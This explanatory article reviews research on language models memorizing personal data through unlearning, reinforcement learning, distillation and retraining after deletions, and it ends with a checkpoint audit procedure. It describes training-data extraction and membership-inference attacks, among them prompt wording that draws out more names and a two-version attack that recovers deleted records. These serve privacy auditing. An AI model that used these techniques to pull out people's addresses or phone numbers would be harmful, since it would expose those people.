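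DPO worked far better on the larger, 8-billion-weight model, where it nearly eliminated names in every test, though that model's quality score on the hospital task fell from 0.739 to 0.701. On the same model, UnDial reduced the count of any name but slightly raised both greedy counts. On the 1-billion-weight model, neither method helped in the plain greedy test, but the count fell by about 40% under sampling.

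The small model's apparent drop from 91 to 31 comes mostly from one unusually high fine-tuning run. Without that run, the fine-tuned model averaged about 34 names in that test, compared with 31.0 after DPO and 29.0 after UnDial. The average number of distinct names was 14.0 before either method, 13.0 after DPO and 13.8 after UnDial. The larger model's results come from a single run, so it is unclear how much they would vary between runs.

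### Withheld or lost

An extraction count of zero can occur when a model has lost a name or when it still stores the name but doesn't output it. Another prompt or a little more training can bring out a stored name. The name is lost if nobody can extract it more easily than from a model that never trained on the record.

The 8-billion-weight model appears to have learned to withhold names in general. After DPO, it produced three names in the first-letter test, while the original Llama got 83 right. If DPO had removed only what fine-tuning added, the model should still have guessed about as well as the original. DPO also brought the small model down to 2,616 names on the synthetic financial documents, well below its count before fine-tuning. A model that writes a placeholder wherever a name belongs would produce these results whether or not it still had the names memorized.

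Different prompts can reveal withheld data, but they can also lead a model to guess more names. The hospital researchers put instructions around the true training prefix, for instance telling the small model that this was a data recovery task. After DPO, that wording raised the number of names the model produced from anywhere in the dataset from 1,163 to 45,124. Nearly all of these were probably guesses, because the original model produced 45,637 names with the same wording before any training on the records. The researchers take the increase as a sign that plain prompts greatly underestimate memorization.

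The stricter count gives no evidence that the small model still stores names it has stopped producing. When given the first letter, the DPO model produced 31 correct names from the plain prefix and between 8 and 23 from the other wordings. The researchers did not report this test for the larger model, where DPO had the strongest effect and the question matters more. They could also have compared the probability of each true name in the DPO model and the original model, or briefly fine-tuned the DPO model on other data. In an experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, that kind of fine-tuning restored almost all of the unlearned news articles.

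Evidence from a task that does not involve memorized training data shows that a model's output can worsen while the relevant information remains readable inside the model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%. A probe, a small classifier trained to read the same information from the model's internal activity, showed no clear decline, though some information may still have been lost.

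### Rewarding recall of unrelated facts

Reinforcement learning can also make withheld personal data easier to extract. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models to answer 1,052 questions about obscure facts. An answer earned a reward of 1.0 if it contained the correct fact and 0.1 if it did not. They report that the training data contained no email addresses or other personal data, although one of their sample questions asks for a named person's birthday.

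They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If four are correct, each correct answer's advantage is 1 and each wrong answer's is −1. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer more strongly when the model rarely recalls the fact.

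The researchers tested the models on the email addresses of 200 Enron employees, leaving out addresses that followed common patterns such as firstname.lastname. They asked for each address in five ways, with up to ten attempts, and also asked the models to list any Enron addresses.

| Model | Target addresses recovered, before and after | Real addresses listed, before and after | Refusal rate, before and after |
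|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 and 10 | 0 and 16 | 86.3% and 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 and 27 | 5 and 65 | 12.9% and 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 and 74 | 50 and 83 | 8.8% and 8.8% |

DeepSeek's refusal rate did not change, so fewer refusals cannot explain its increase. Zhang and Mireshghallah conclude that rewarding a model for recalling obscure facts also makes it better at recalling other memorized information, including addresses.

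The check for guessing used 100 invented employees, and Qwen3-8B recovered none of their addresses at any point in training. This is a weak control, because the invented addresses combined part of a name with a random two-digit number and were almost impossible to guess. Real addresses outside the common patterns may still follow less common ones that a model could guess. A model that had never trained on the Enron emails would have been a better control. In the open-ended test, about 82% of the addresses DeepSeek listed were real, both before and after training, so false addresses increased roughly in proportion to real ones. The table uses the checkpoint with the highest recovery for each model, which somewhat overstates the typical effect.

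Pappu and colleagues found instead that reinforcement learning left memorization unchanged or reduced it. Several differences between the experiments could help explain the conflicting results. Zhang and Mireshghallah did not penalize the model for moving away from its starting version, rewarded factual recall instead of good code, and allowed repeated attempts instead of one greedy output. Their addresses came from pre-training data, while Pappu and colleagues' Python programs came from fine-tuning data. Nobody has yet run the factual-recall experiment on a model fine-tuned on a company's own records.

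### False statements that models keep

Reinforcement learning can also make a model memorize its own output. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studied this with false statements. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often reward only the final answer. If the answer is correct, training makes the whole chain more probable, including any false statements in it.

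The researchers trained six open models on questions about stories or general knowledge. They collected false statements from reasoning chains that had ended in a correct answer and made each statement one of four options in a multiple-choice question. They compared how often the models chose the false statement before and after the update that rewarded it. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. The log-probability of the rewarded statements also rose sharply, so the effect is not limited to multiple-choice tests.

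Models memorized statements they later retracted about as strongly as those they did not retract. The effect was strongest for hard questions, where GRPO gives the rare correct answer a large advantage.

After a second epoch, the models still generally chose the false statements about as often as they had soon after first being rewarded for them. Jagielski and colleagues, by contrast, found that memorization of planted records faded. But the models may have written the same statements and been rewarded for them again during the second epoch, so the second epoch does not measure retention without rehearsal. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 reduced the effect by only 0.52 points on the story questions.

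The same mechanism could in principle strengthen a model's memorization of a real phone number. If the model writes a memorized number in its reasoning and then answers correctly, rewarding the answer also makes the model more likely to write that number again. Atmakuru and Goyal did not test personal data, and choosing a statement from four options is much easier than writing a phone number unaided.

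### Distillation into a smaller model

In distillation, the smaller model (the student) has its own weights, so it may never learn the personal data that the larger model (the teacher) memorized during fine-tuning.

*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much memorized text passes from teacher to student, which Xiong and colleagues had listed as an open question. Unlike Borkar's email experiment, this study used general web and encyclopedia text. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher, Pythia 12B, on a million web passages. They then trained two copies of Pythia 1.4B on the same passages, one by ordinary fine-tuning and one by distillation. They tested for discoverable memorization with 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations.

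They first used soft distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. At each position it minimizes

T² × Σ teacher(v) × log(teacher(v) / student(v)),

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. The temperature T flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison. Suppose the teacher gives the correct next digit a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. With T = 2, the value used in the study, the correct digit's share in the comparison falls to 0.5, so the other digits have much more influence on the student. Raising the temperature further reduced memorization.

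The table shows the share of passages memorized by each model.

| Model family and text | Teacher | Small model, ordinary fine-tuning | Small model, soft distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, web | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Pythia, Wikipedia | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| OLMo 2, web | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen 3, web | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

Distillation cut memorization by more than half in every row. The Pythia, OLMo and Qwen students also predicted unseen web text better than the fine-tuned models of the same size. For Pythia on web text, the teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the ordinarily fine-tuned model had not, and the student reproduced 18 of them.

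Borkar and colleagues attribute the reduction in memorization to the training signal. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the probability of the true next token towards 1 even when the small model can't learn the pattern behind it. Distillation lets the student spread its probability over several tokens when it can't match the teacher's confidence. As evidence, they show that the student gave lower probability to 696 passages that both other models had memorized. But they had selected those passages because the student failed to reproduce them, so the lower probability is unsurprising. The student's lower overall rate of memorization is better evidence that the training signal matters.

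Hard distillation trains the student on text generated by the teacher. Developers use it when they can't see the teacher's probabilities, for example when the teacher is available only through a commercial service. The researchers gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of every passage and had it continue each one by greedy decoding. They tested for memorization the same way, so the new training data contained exact continuations of the roughly 3,300 passages that the teacher had memorized.

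The resulting student still memorized only 0.07% of the passages, the same rate as with soft distillation. But it reproduced 50 passages that the teacher had memorized and the ordinarily fine-tuned model had not, about 2.7 times as many as the soft-distilled student. The absolute risk was small, at 50 passages in a million, but a small model would not normally memorize these passages from the original data.

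Barbero and colleagues sampled about 930,000 examples from a post-trained OLMo 2 model, many of them close to its real training examples, and used them to fine-tune another model. On most benchmarks, the new model did about as well as one trained on the original data. Training on a teacher model's outputs can therefore amount to training indirectly on its data, although most of what passed through in this case was content and style rather than exact strings.

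It is uncertain how well the distillation results apply to phone numbers and addresses. Nearly 96% of the passages that the soft-distilled Pythia student memorized were also memorized by both the teacher and the fine-tuned small model. These tended to be repetitive texts that compress well. A random record number is harder to compress, which suggests a student would be less likely to memorize it. But such a number is much shorter than 50 tokens, and fine-tuning data may repeat it many times, whereas the web passages had no exact duplicates.

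Developers can identify many of the risky passages before distillation. Borkar and colleagues trained a classifier on how well a passage compresses and how easily the teacher predicts it. In tests with three unmemorized passages for every memorized one, the classifier found all the memorized passages, and 99.4% of the passages it flagged were memorized. At the same error rates, it would flag the 706 memorized passages in the full million along with roughly 2,000 harmless ones, so a developer could discard everything it flagged and lose little training data. When the researchers removed the 706 passages and repeated the distillation, the new student memorized four passages, none of which the first student had memorized.

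## Retraining after records are added or removed

When new users agree to share their data or existing users ask for theirs to be deleted, a company might go back to the base model, the one it had before fine-tuning, and fine-tune it again on the revised dataset. Preference training and further fine-tuning, by contrast, continue from a model that has already trained on the personal data. Retraining without the deleted records is called exact unlearning because the new model never trains on them. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead, and later training can sometimes reverse it.

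It makes a large difference whether retraining continues from the existing model or starts over without the removed records. *Second-Order Information Matters* (2024) describes a test on GPT-Neo (125 million weights) after 15 epochs of training on 100,000 samples of Enron email. Given the first ten tokens of each text and ten attempts at it, the model reproduced 20 of 128 chosen texts. Continuing to train it on the remaining data took about an hour and left all 20 extractable. Starting over without the 128 texts took about 14 hours and left none extractable. The most effective approximate method took 18 minutes and left five.

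Retraining from the base model also discards the old fine-tuned weights. If the new model outputs an address that the old one did not, the cause must be the revised data or randomness in training. It cannot be assisted memorization, in which further training brings out something the same model learned earlier.

### Adding addresses

Borkar and colleagues shuffled their Enron addresses and built ten datasets. The first contained 10% of the addresses, and each later one added another 10% to the dataset before it. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base GPT-2 XL model on each dataset for three epochs and tested all ten models with the same web snippets. The table shows how many addresses they extracted from five of the models.

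| Share of addresses in the training data | All training addresses, sampling | First tenth, sampling | First half, sampling | First half, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| 50% | 57 | 12 | 57 | 13 |
| 70% | 129 | 20 | 94 | 9 |
| 90% | 216 | 26 | 114 | 14 |
| 100% | 283 | 39 | 141 | 14 |

Training on all of the addresses instead of half raised the number extracted by sampling from 57 to 283. About half of the 283 were newly added addresses. The other 141 came from the original half, so addresses already in the data became about 2.5 times as likely to be extracted. Among the first tenth of addresses, the number extracted rose from 5 to 39, nearly eightfold (the paper's abstract gives about 7.5).

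For every pair of models, the researchers compared how many of the addresses that both had trained on they could extract from each. In 41 of 45 comparisons, they extracted more of these shared addresses from the model with more training addresses. They calculate that chance would produce this less than once in 100 million times. That overstates the certainty, because the calculation treats the comparisons as independent, although each of the ten models appears in nine of them. But they found the same pattern after one and two epochs, and report similar results for the congressional hearings and Gemma 2B.

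### Stronger memory or more addresses

The added addresses may not have strengthened the model's memory of the old ones. The surrounding encyclopedia text stayed the same, so addresses were ten times as common in the full dataset as in the smallest one. A model trained on the full dataset may therefore write addresses about ten times as often when it continues a web snippet. If each address is as likely as before to be a particular person's, the chance of exposing that person's address also rises about tenfold, even if the model hasn't memorized it any better.

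This simple estimate comes close to the results. For the first tenth of the addresses, it predicts a tenfold rise, and the researchers observed an almost eightfold one. For the first half, it predicts a doubling, and they observed a 2.5-fold rise. Greedy decoding extracted 13 addresses from the first half before the other half was added and 14 afterwards. These counts are small, but they don't suggest that the model had memorized the old addresses much more strongly.

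The model trained on half of the addresses can serve as a control, because any address it generates from the other half must be a guess. Borkar and colleagues do not report how many of these there were. They chart how many addresses each model generated, but only to compare sampling with greedy decoding. Zhang and Mireshghallah checked in their reinforcement learning study whether false addresses increased along with real ones. Doing the same here, and measuring the probability of each old address after its true training prefix, would show whether the model recalls more training addresses or just generates more addresses overall.

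Revealing a person's address harms them whether the model is writing too many addresses or has memorized the text more strongly. A developer could deal with the first problem by filtering the model's output, but stronger memorization would also expose people to someone who knows part of the original text.

### Removing addresses

Borkar and colleagues prompted the fine-tuned model with 25,000 fixed snippets under greedy decoding, deleted every training address it produced, and fine-tuned the base model again on the remaining data. The first retrained model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it did produce some others from the training data. They repeated the process, and after the fourth update the model produced no training addresses in response to the same prompts.

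That final result depends heavily on the decoding method. Sampling extracts far more addresses than greedy decoding, so sampling might still have extracted many addresses from the last model.

New addresses also appeared when the researchers deleted a random 10% of all addresses instead of the extracted ones. This is compatible with the finding that adding addresses raises everyone's risk, because the number of people exposed can fall while some individuals become newly exposed. The addition experiment shows such a fall, since its model trained on 90% of the addresses is what a company would get by deleting a random tenth from the full set and retraining. Among the people who remained, sampling extracted 216 addresses from this model, compared with 251 from the model trained on everything.

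### Deletion or chance

Identical training runs can produce slightly different models because of tiny differences in graphics processors' arithmetic. To measure this effect, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models on the original data with the same settings and data order. The models retrained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than these reruns in all five trials, for both targeted and random deletions, so hardware variation does not explain the result.

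The control misses some kinds of chance variation. Deleting one address moves the boundaries of every later 128-token block of training text, so a model retrained after a deletion trains on different blocks, while the reruns repeated the original ones exactly. Such details can matter. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) shows that changing the random seed, which set the order of the data, often changed whether an attack correctly identified a particular training example. A better control would delete the same amount of ordinary text and leave all the addresses in place.

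In the original model, the newly exposed addresses had low perplexity, similar to that of the addresses it already produced and lower than that of addresses no model ever produced. Borkar and colleagues conclude that the newly exposed addresses were already close to being extractable. A developer could rank the remaining addresses by perplexity before retraining and check the lowest ones first, although low perplexity may mean only that an address is easy to guess.

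Greedy decoding may explain some of the new addresses, because it doesn't output an address that ranks just behind another. Suppose a snippet leads the model to write Alice's address, with Bob's a close second. If the company deletes Alice's address and retrains, the same snippet may now produce Bob's, even though the model hasn't memorized his address any better. Sampling would probably have extracted Bob's address from the original model too. The researchers do not report how many of the new addresses sampling could have extracted before the deletion.

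### The privacy onion effect

The idea behind the deletion experiment comes from *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022), which found that removing the training examples most vulnerable to an attack makes other examples vulnerable in their place.

Researchers trained 200,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small labelled photographs, to measure how vulnerable each photograph was to a membership inference attack. With a limit of one false alarm per 10,000 unseen photographs, the attack identified 1.5% of the training photographs. Leaving the 5,000 most vulnerable photographs out of the calculation lowered this to 0.1%, so deleting them from the training data should have made the attack 15 times less successful. When the researchers deleted them and retrained, the attack still identified 0.6% of the rest.

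They then ruled out several explanations:

- **Noisy measurement.** Two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most vulnerable photographs.
- **A smaller dataset.** Deleting 5,000 random photographs left the attack's success almost unchanged.
- **Freed capacity.** A model might use the room left by deleted photographs to memorize others. But when the researchers filled the gap with 5,000 mislabelled photographs from another collection, the remaining photographs were no better protected.
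- **Duplicates.** The effect persisted after they removed duplicate photographs.

The researchers' explanation is that unusual examples make similar ones harder to detect. Suppose three photographs show a rare type of aircraft. Each helps the model classify the other two, so removing one changes the model little. Deleting two leaves the third as the only source for that aircraft, which makes it much easier to detect. The results for the ten photographs without duplicates whose risk had risen most fit this explanation. For each, deleting 25 carefully chosen photographs caused more than half of the increase in risk that deleting all 5,000 had caused.

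*The Impact of Generalization Techniques* (2024) also reports the effect in image classifiers, after removing three layers of outliers and retraining each time.

### Evidence from language models

In an earlier test on a language model, *Second-Order Information Matters* reports retraining GPT-Neo on about 2,000 science questions after removing those with an exposure above 6. Some questions previously below this threshold then rose above it. The study describes no rerun on the unchanged data, so some of those questions may have crossed the threshold by chance. Removing random questions did not significantly shift the overall distribution of exposure.

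Deleting random photographs barely affected the attack in the image experiment, whereas deleting random email addresses made new ones extractable. The results are not directly comparable, because the image experiment measured an average, which can stay level while individual records become more or less vulnerable. But the difference suggests that the email results may combine a true onion effect with the movement of addresses across the extraction threshold that almost any change to the data would cause.

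Borkar and colleagues leave open whether approximate unlearning also exposes other people's addresses. The closest evidence comes from *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026), which tested five unlearning methods on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard attack correctly labelled 80.3% of the retained photographs as training data before retraining and 90.9% afterwards. With gradient ascent, an approximate method that trains the model to do worse on the deleted records, the figure rose from 79.1% to 88.0%. These percentages cover only retained photographs, and they would also rise if the attack labelled more photographs of every kind as training data, so the comparison also needs the false alarm rate on unseen photographs.

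Approximate unlearning can also protect people other than those who asked for deletion. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when a model unlearned some Enron records, it also tended to forget others with similar gradients, whether or not the people had emailed each other. The effect also depends on the model's history. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes six versions of Llama 3.2 3B that had gone through different training sequences. After the same unlearning procedure, all six had forgotten the original wording of the deleted text, but only two had also forgotten paraphrases of it. A company therefore cannot assume that approximate unlearning will affect other people's records the way retraining would.

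### What a deletion request achieves

Retraining protects the deleted record well if the base model was not trained on it and no copy remains elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, such as in a colleague's mailbox. The new model may still generate the correct address, but it cannot have learned it from the deleted record.

The old model remains a risk if anyone has kept a copy. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed that an attacker with both models can extract more than one with only the old model. For each possible next token, their attack calculates

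score = log p(new model) + w × (log p(old model) − log p(new model)),

with w greater than 1. This favours tokens that became less probable when the company removed the data. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.4 in the old model and 0.1 in the new one, while a common word has 0.5 in both. The old model alone would choose the common word. With w = 2, the correct token's score is log 1.6 and the common word's is log 0.5, so the attack chooses the correct token.

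The researchers gave the models the first half of each deleted text and counted how often they reproduced the second half exactly. On one benchmark, the new Phi-1.5 model reproduced 0.4% of the texts and the old one 10.1%, while the attack using both reproduced 22.4%. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 1.3%, 38.4% and 43.8%. A company that retrains should therefore also withdraw the old model, although it cannot recall downloaded copies of an open model.

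When a model is retrained after records are added or removed, earlier privacy test results no longer apply to the other people in the data. Carlini and colleagues argue that a privacy audit holds only for the exact dataset and model tested. They also describe a possible attack in which someone requests the deletion of selected records to expose a particular person. *What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?* (2023) likewise calls for "dynamic privacy auditing" of deployed models.

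After each deletion, the company needs to test the retrained model on the remaining records. It should use both sampling and greedy decoding, and prompt with both true training prefixes and web snippets. Because retraining is expensive, companies may process deletion requests in batches, which would also reduce how often they have to repeat the test.

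## What testing every checkpoint shows that testing the final model does not

A company that retrains a model after a deletion would normally test only the finished model. Borkar and colleagues point out that researchers and companies usually measure memorization at the end of training. This shows which strings are extractable at that point, but not how long they have been extractable or whether others were extractable earlier.

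### What developers report

Google's recent model reports give a single result per model. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google ran the usual test for discoverable memorization on a large sample of training passages, using 50-token prompts and continuations and counting both exact matches and outputs within an edit distance of 10%. An automatic detector flagged no personal information in the memorized outputs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same test on more than 700,000 documents, with the same result. For *VaultGemma* (2025), Google tested about a million samples and detected no memorization, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorized a detectable amount.

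The detector tends to flag too much, so it probably missed little personal data in the outputs it checked. But Google ran it only on outputs that already counted as memorized. If a model reproduces a ten-token email address correctly but then continues with the wrong text, the 50-token output doesn't count as memorized, and Google doesn't check it for the address. These results therefore cover personal data inside long memorized passages and provide little evidence about short strings on their own.

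Sample size also limits what a test can rule out. If a million randomly drawn passages produce no hits, the true rate could still be as high as about three per million (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or about 3,000 in a collection of a billion passages.

The Gemma 3 report does not specify whether Google tested the models before or after instruction tuning, or whether the sample included data from later stages. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no memorization rate. It states that the developers filtered "certain personal information" out of the training data, but not how much the models memorized of any personal information the filters missed.

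Researchers often choose a checkpoint before they measure privacy. Noor and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best average score on three tasks before trying to extract the planted secrets. This made the comparison of training methods fair, because the privacy results could not influence the choice. A company choosing a checkpoint to release has no such reason to ignore privacy. If two checkpoints do the job equally well, it can release the one that exposes fewer people, but only if it has tested both.

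### The five addresses again

In the earlier example, a company fine-tuned a model on five invented addresses, A to E, and tested it at four checkpoints. The table shows what the company would have found with fewer tests.

| Checkpoints tested | Addresses found | Missed, but extractable at another checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 only | A, D | B, C |
| 4 only | A, C, D | B |
| All four | A, B, C, D | None |

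C and D can both be extracted at checkpoint 4, but their histories differ. D was extractable at the first test after the model trained on it, while C became extractable only at checkpoint 3. A company that wants to know what made C extractable should therefore start with the text the model trained on between checkpoints 2 and 3. D was not extractable at checkpoint 3 but was again at checkpoint 4, so a single negative test would be poor evidence that D is safe.

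Who is exposed depends on which checkpoint the company releases. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 each expose two people, but only A is exposed at all of them. Releasing checkpoint 3 instead of 4 protects D, while releasing checkpoint 2 protects C but exposes D. No choice of checkpoint protects A, so the company needs another remedy for A, such as removing the address and retraining.

The example also shows why the test at each checkpoint should cover data from earlier training, not only data added since the last checkpoint. Suppose that at checkpoint 3 the company looks only for addresses the model has trained on since checkpoint 2. None of the five is among them, so the company misses A and C, which are both extractable.

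### How well one checkpoint predicts another

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) asked whether an engineer could tell partway through a training run which passages the finished model would memorize. They tested seven evenly spaced checkpoints of Pythia models by prompting with 32 tokens from a passage and checking whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 32.

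The earliest checkpoint of Pythia 12B was saved after 23 million of the run's 146 million training sequences. The finished model still reproduced 91.8% of the passages that this checkpoint had memorized (the checkpoint's precision as a forecast), so testing only the finished model would miss about 8% of them. The checkpoint had memorized only 50.0% of the passages that the finished model would reproduce (its recall), so a test at that point would have missed the other half.

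In the study's corrected figures, partly trained models do not predict final memorization better than smaller, fully trained models. The table compares the two at similar amounts of training compute, estimated from the number of weights and the amount of training text. An early draft of the study reported much higher recall because of an error in the analysis code.

| Model used to predict the finished 12B model | Share of its training cost | Precision | Recall |
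|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, finished | 8% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| 12B, after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 2.8B, finished | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 12B, after 44 million sequences | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 6.9B, finished | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B, after 85 million sequences | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |

In each pair, the smaller, fully trained model identified more of the passages with the same amount of compute or less. The comparison is rough because the researchers appear to have compared checkpoints only on the first 23 million sequences. They recommend neither method to engineers who need to be sure that a model will not memorize something.

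They also suggested putting sensitive strings at the start of training, so that an early test could give a warning. This relied on an earlier finding that when a passage appears in training does not affect whether the model memorizes it. The later Hubble experiments contradict that finding, so moving the strings would change whether the model memorizes them, which is what the early test is supposed to predict.

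Later work gets more information from early checkpoints by measuring loss instead of exact matches. Eichin and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 128 Pythia 1B sequences, half of which the finished model had memorized. Using only the loss at step 10,000 of 143,000, a classifier labeled 84.4% of them correctly. Adding measures of how training updates affected each sequence raised accuracy to 90.6%, and to 96.1% by step 40,000. At step 10,000, the model already ranked the correct token first at more than 80% of positions in the memorized sequences, and most of this progress did not show up in an exact-match test. If only 1% of sequences were memorized, a classifier that was 90.6% accurate on both memorized and unmemorized sequences would wrongly flag about ten sequences for every one it flagged correctly.

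For personal data, *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports that the rate at which Pythia repeated such data stayed constant from step 70,000 to the end of training. The set of people whose data is repeated can change even when the rate does not, as the first three checkpoints in the five-address example show, so someone who tracked only the rate might stop testing halfway and miss those changes. The same study found that the 6.9-billion-weight model completed 3.28% of phone numbers in full and got the area code right in 19.67% of cases. Area codes are easier to guess than whole numbers, so some of the correct area codes may have been guesses rather than signs of partial memorization.

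### Does only the released model matter?

The case for testing every checkpoint is weaker when a company keeps its checkpoints private, releases one closed model and never updates it. Attackers can then query only the released model, so nobody outside the company can extract address B. The effort spent on finding B might be better spent on trying more prompts on the released model. Many models, however, do not meet these conditions.

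Some developers publish their checkpoints. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) used the public checkpoints of Pythia, which are available every 1,000 training steps for models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When checkpoints are public, everyone whose data can be extracted from any of them is at risk, even if the data can't be extracted from the final model.

Others may also fine-tune a released model, which can make it produce data that it did not produce before. Checkpoints from before the release are only indirect evidence of this risk. A more direct test is to fine-tune several copies of the released model on ordinary data and check for the same strings. The checkpoint history helps in choosing which strings to check, since a string that appeared and then disappeared during training, like D, is probably close to being extractable.

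Comparing two successive versions of a model can reveal more than testing either one alone. Wu and colleagues showed this for deleted records, and the same reasoning applies to added ones. Suppose someone wants John Smith's email address. The first version of a model gives john.smith a probability of 5% and jsmith42 a probability of 0.01%. After the company fine-tunes the model on new records that include jsmith42, the probabilities are 5% and 0.2%. The second version still gives the wrong address a higher probability, but comparing the two versions shows that only the probability of jsmith42 rose, by a factor of 20, which identifies it as the right one.

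A public base model can serve as the first version. Mireshghallah and colleagues' membership attack, for example, compared fine-tuned GPT-2 models with the original. If a company fine-tunes an open model and lets outsiders see token probabilities, they can compare the two versions. If it shows only generated text, the attack is harder, because estimating a probability of 0.2% takes thousands of samples. An auditor has to compare the versions to measure this kind of leak, because testing each one separately will not measure it.

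### Costs and false alarms

Biderman and colleagues estimate that running a passage through a model takes about a third as much compute as training on it. Testing all of the training data at seven checkpoints would therefore take about 2.3 times as much compute as the training run. They tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence, which reduces the estimate to about 7% of the training compute.

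Fine-tuning data is small enough to test more often. In a three-epoch run, one pass over the data without training takes a ninth of the run's compute, so testing 30 checkpoints would take about 3.3 times the compute of the run. If the personal details and the text just before them make up 5% of the data, testing only those parts at all 30 checkpoints takes about 17% of the run's compute.

False alarms are harder to deal with than cost. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) warns that text a model generates by chance can be mistaken for extracted training data, and every additional test gives chance another opportunity. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of guessing any particular address in one round of testing. With 10,000 addresses, a test of the final model produces about 10 false hits. If the guesses at 30 checkpoints were independent, the chance of at least one correct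 guess per address would be

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%,

or about 300 false hits in all. Real checkpoints resemble each other and tend to repeat the same guesses, so the number should fall somewhere between 10 and 300. To estimate it, the company can run the same tests on addresses that it kept out of training, count hits across all the checkpoints in the same way, and compare the two rates.

Missed detections also distort the history. If every address stayed extractable throughout but each test missed one in five at random, 20% of the addresses found at one checkpoint would be missing at the next and would look forgotten. The forgetting rates in the email experiment were between 12% and 21%, so errors of this size could produce similar figures without any real forgetting. Nobody has measured how often those tests missed an address the model could still produce. Repeating the test on a single checkpoint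 with different prompts would give an estimate.

### A practical audit

A company that fine-tunes a model on personal data could combine these methods as follows.

1. Before training, list the personal details in the data from every stage, and set aside similar records that the model will never train on. A company that starts from an open model often lacks the pre-training data, in which case it can test only the parts that are public.
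2. Fix the prompts and use them at every checkpoint, so that a change in the results comes from the model. Include all three kinds that Luo and colleagues used: true training prefixes, questions that name the person, and general requests for lists. At the end, try some new prompts as well.
3. Use greedy decoding and repeated sampling. Where the true text is known, calculate its probability directly.
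4. Record the loss on every string that the model did not produce, and treat a falling loss as a reason to watch that string more closely.
5. Run the same tests on a control model that never trained on the records. The base model is the cheapest control, but a model fine-tuned on similar records from other people is better. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuning on real-world data sometimes reduced the extraction of dates and postal codes below the base model's level.
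6. Where a string appears or disappears between two checkpoints, search the interval by repeated halving. Eight tests are enough to find the change among 200 updates, provided the string changed only once. If it came and went several times, the search will find just one of the changes.
7. After each later stage, test again for data from that stage and all earlier ones. With four stages, this means ten combinations of model and data instead of four.

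Ordinary release tests cannot replace the last step. When Zhang and Mireshghallah trained Qwen3-8B on unrelated facts with reinforcement learning, the model produced more of the Enron addresses, while its score on a general knowledge test stayed between 78% and 89% with no downward trend. That test had only 60 questions, so it could have missed a small change in ability. But a developer who looked only at that score would have had no reason to suspect that the model was producing more of the addresses.

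### When regulators treat a model as anonymous

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so it matters to a developer whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, and that merely keeping one therefore falls outside the law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, concluded that December in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case.

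Under the Board's test, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They can look at how the developer selected the data, who has access to the model, and how well it withstood attacks such as membership inference and the extraction of training text. The Board set no numerical limit. France's authority, the CNIL, then asked developers in its July 2025 guidance to analyze and document whether their models are anonymous, including by attempting such attacks.

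The Opinion requires the risk to be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average rate of memorization is not enough if the model outputs address A every time. If outsiders can download a model's weights, fine-tuning is arguably among the means they are reasonably likely to use, and testing the released model with ordinary prompts does not cover it. A retrained model also needs its own assessment, but the Opinion does not require developers to test intermediate checkpoints.

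To show that a model is anonymous, a developer has to rely largely on failed attacks, which do not prove that the model has memorized nothing. The argument is stronger if the developer can also show that the model assigns people's details no higher probability than a control model that never trained on those details.
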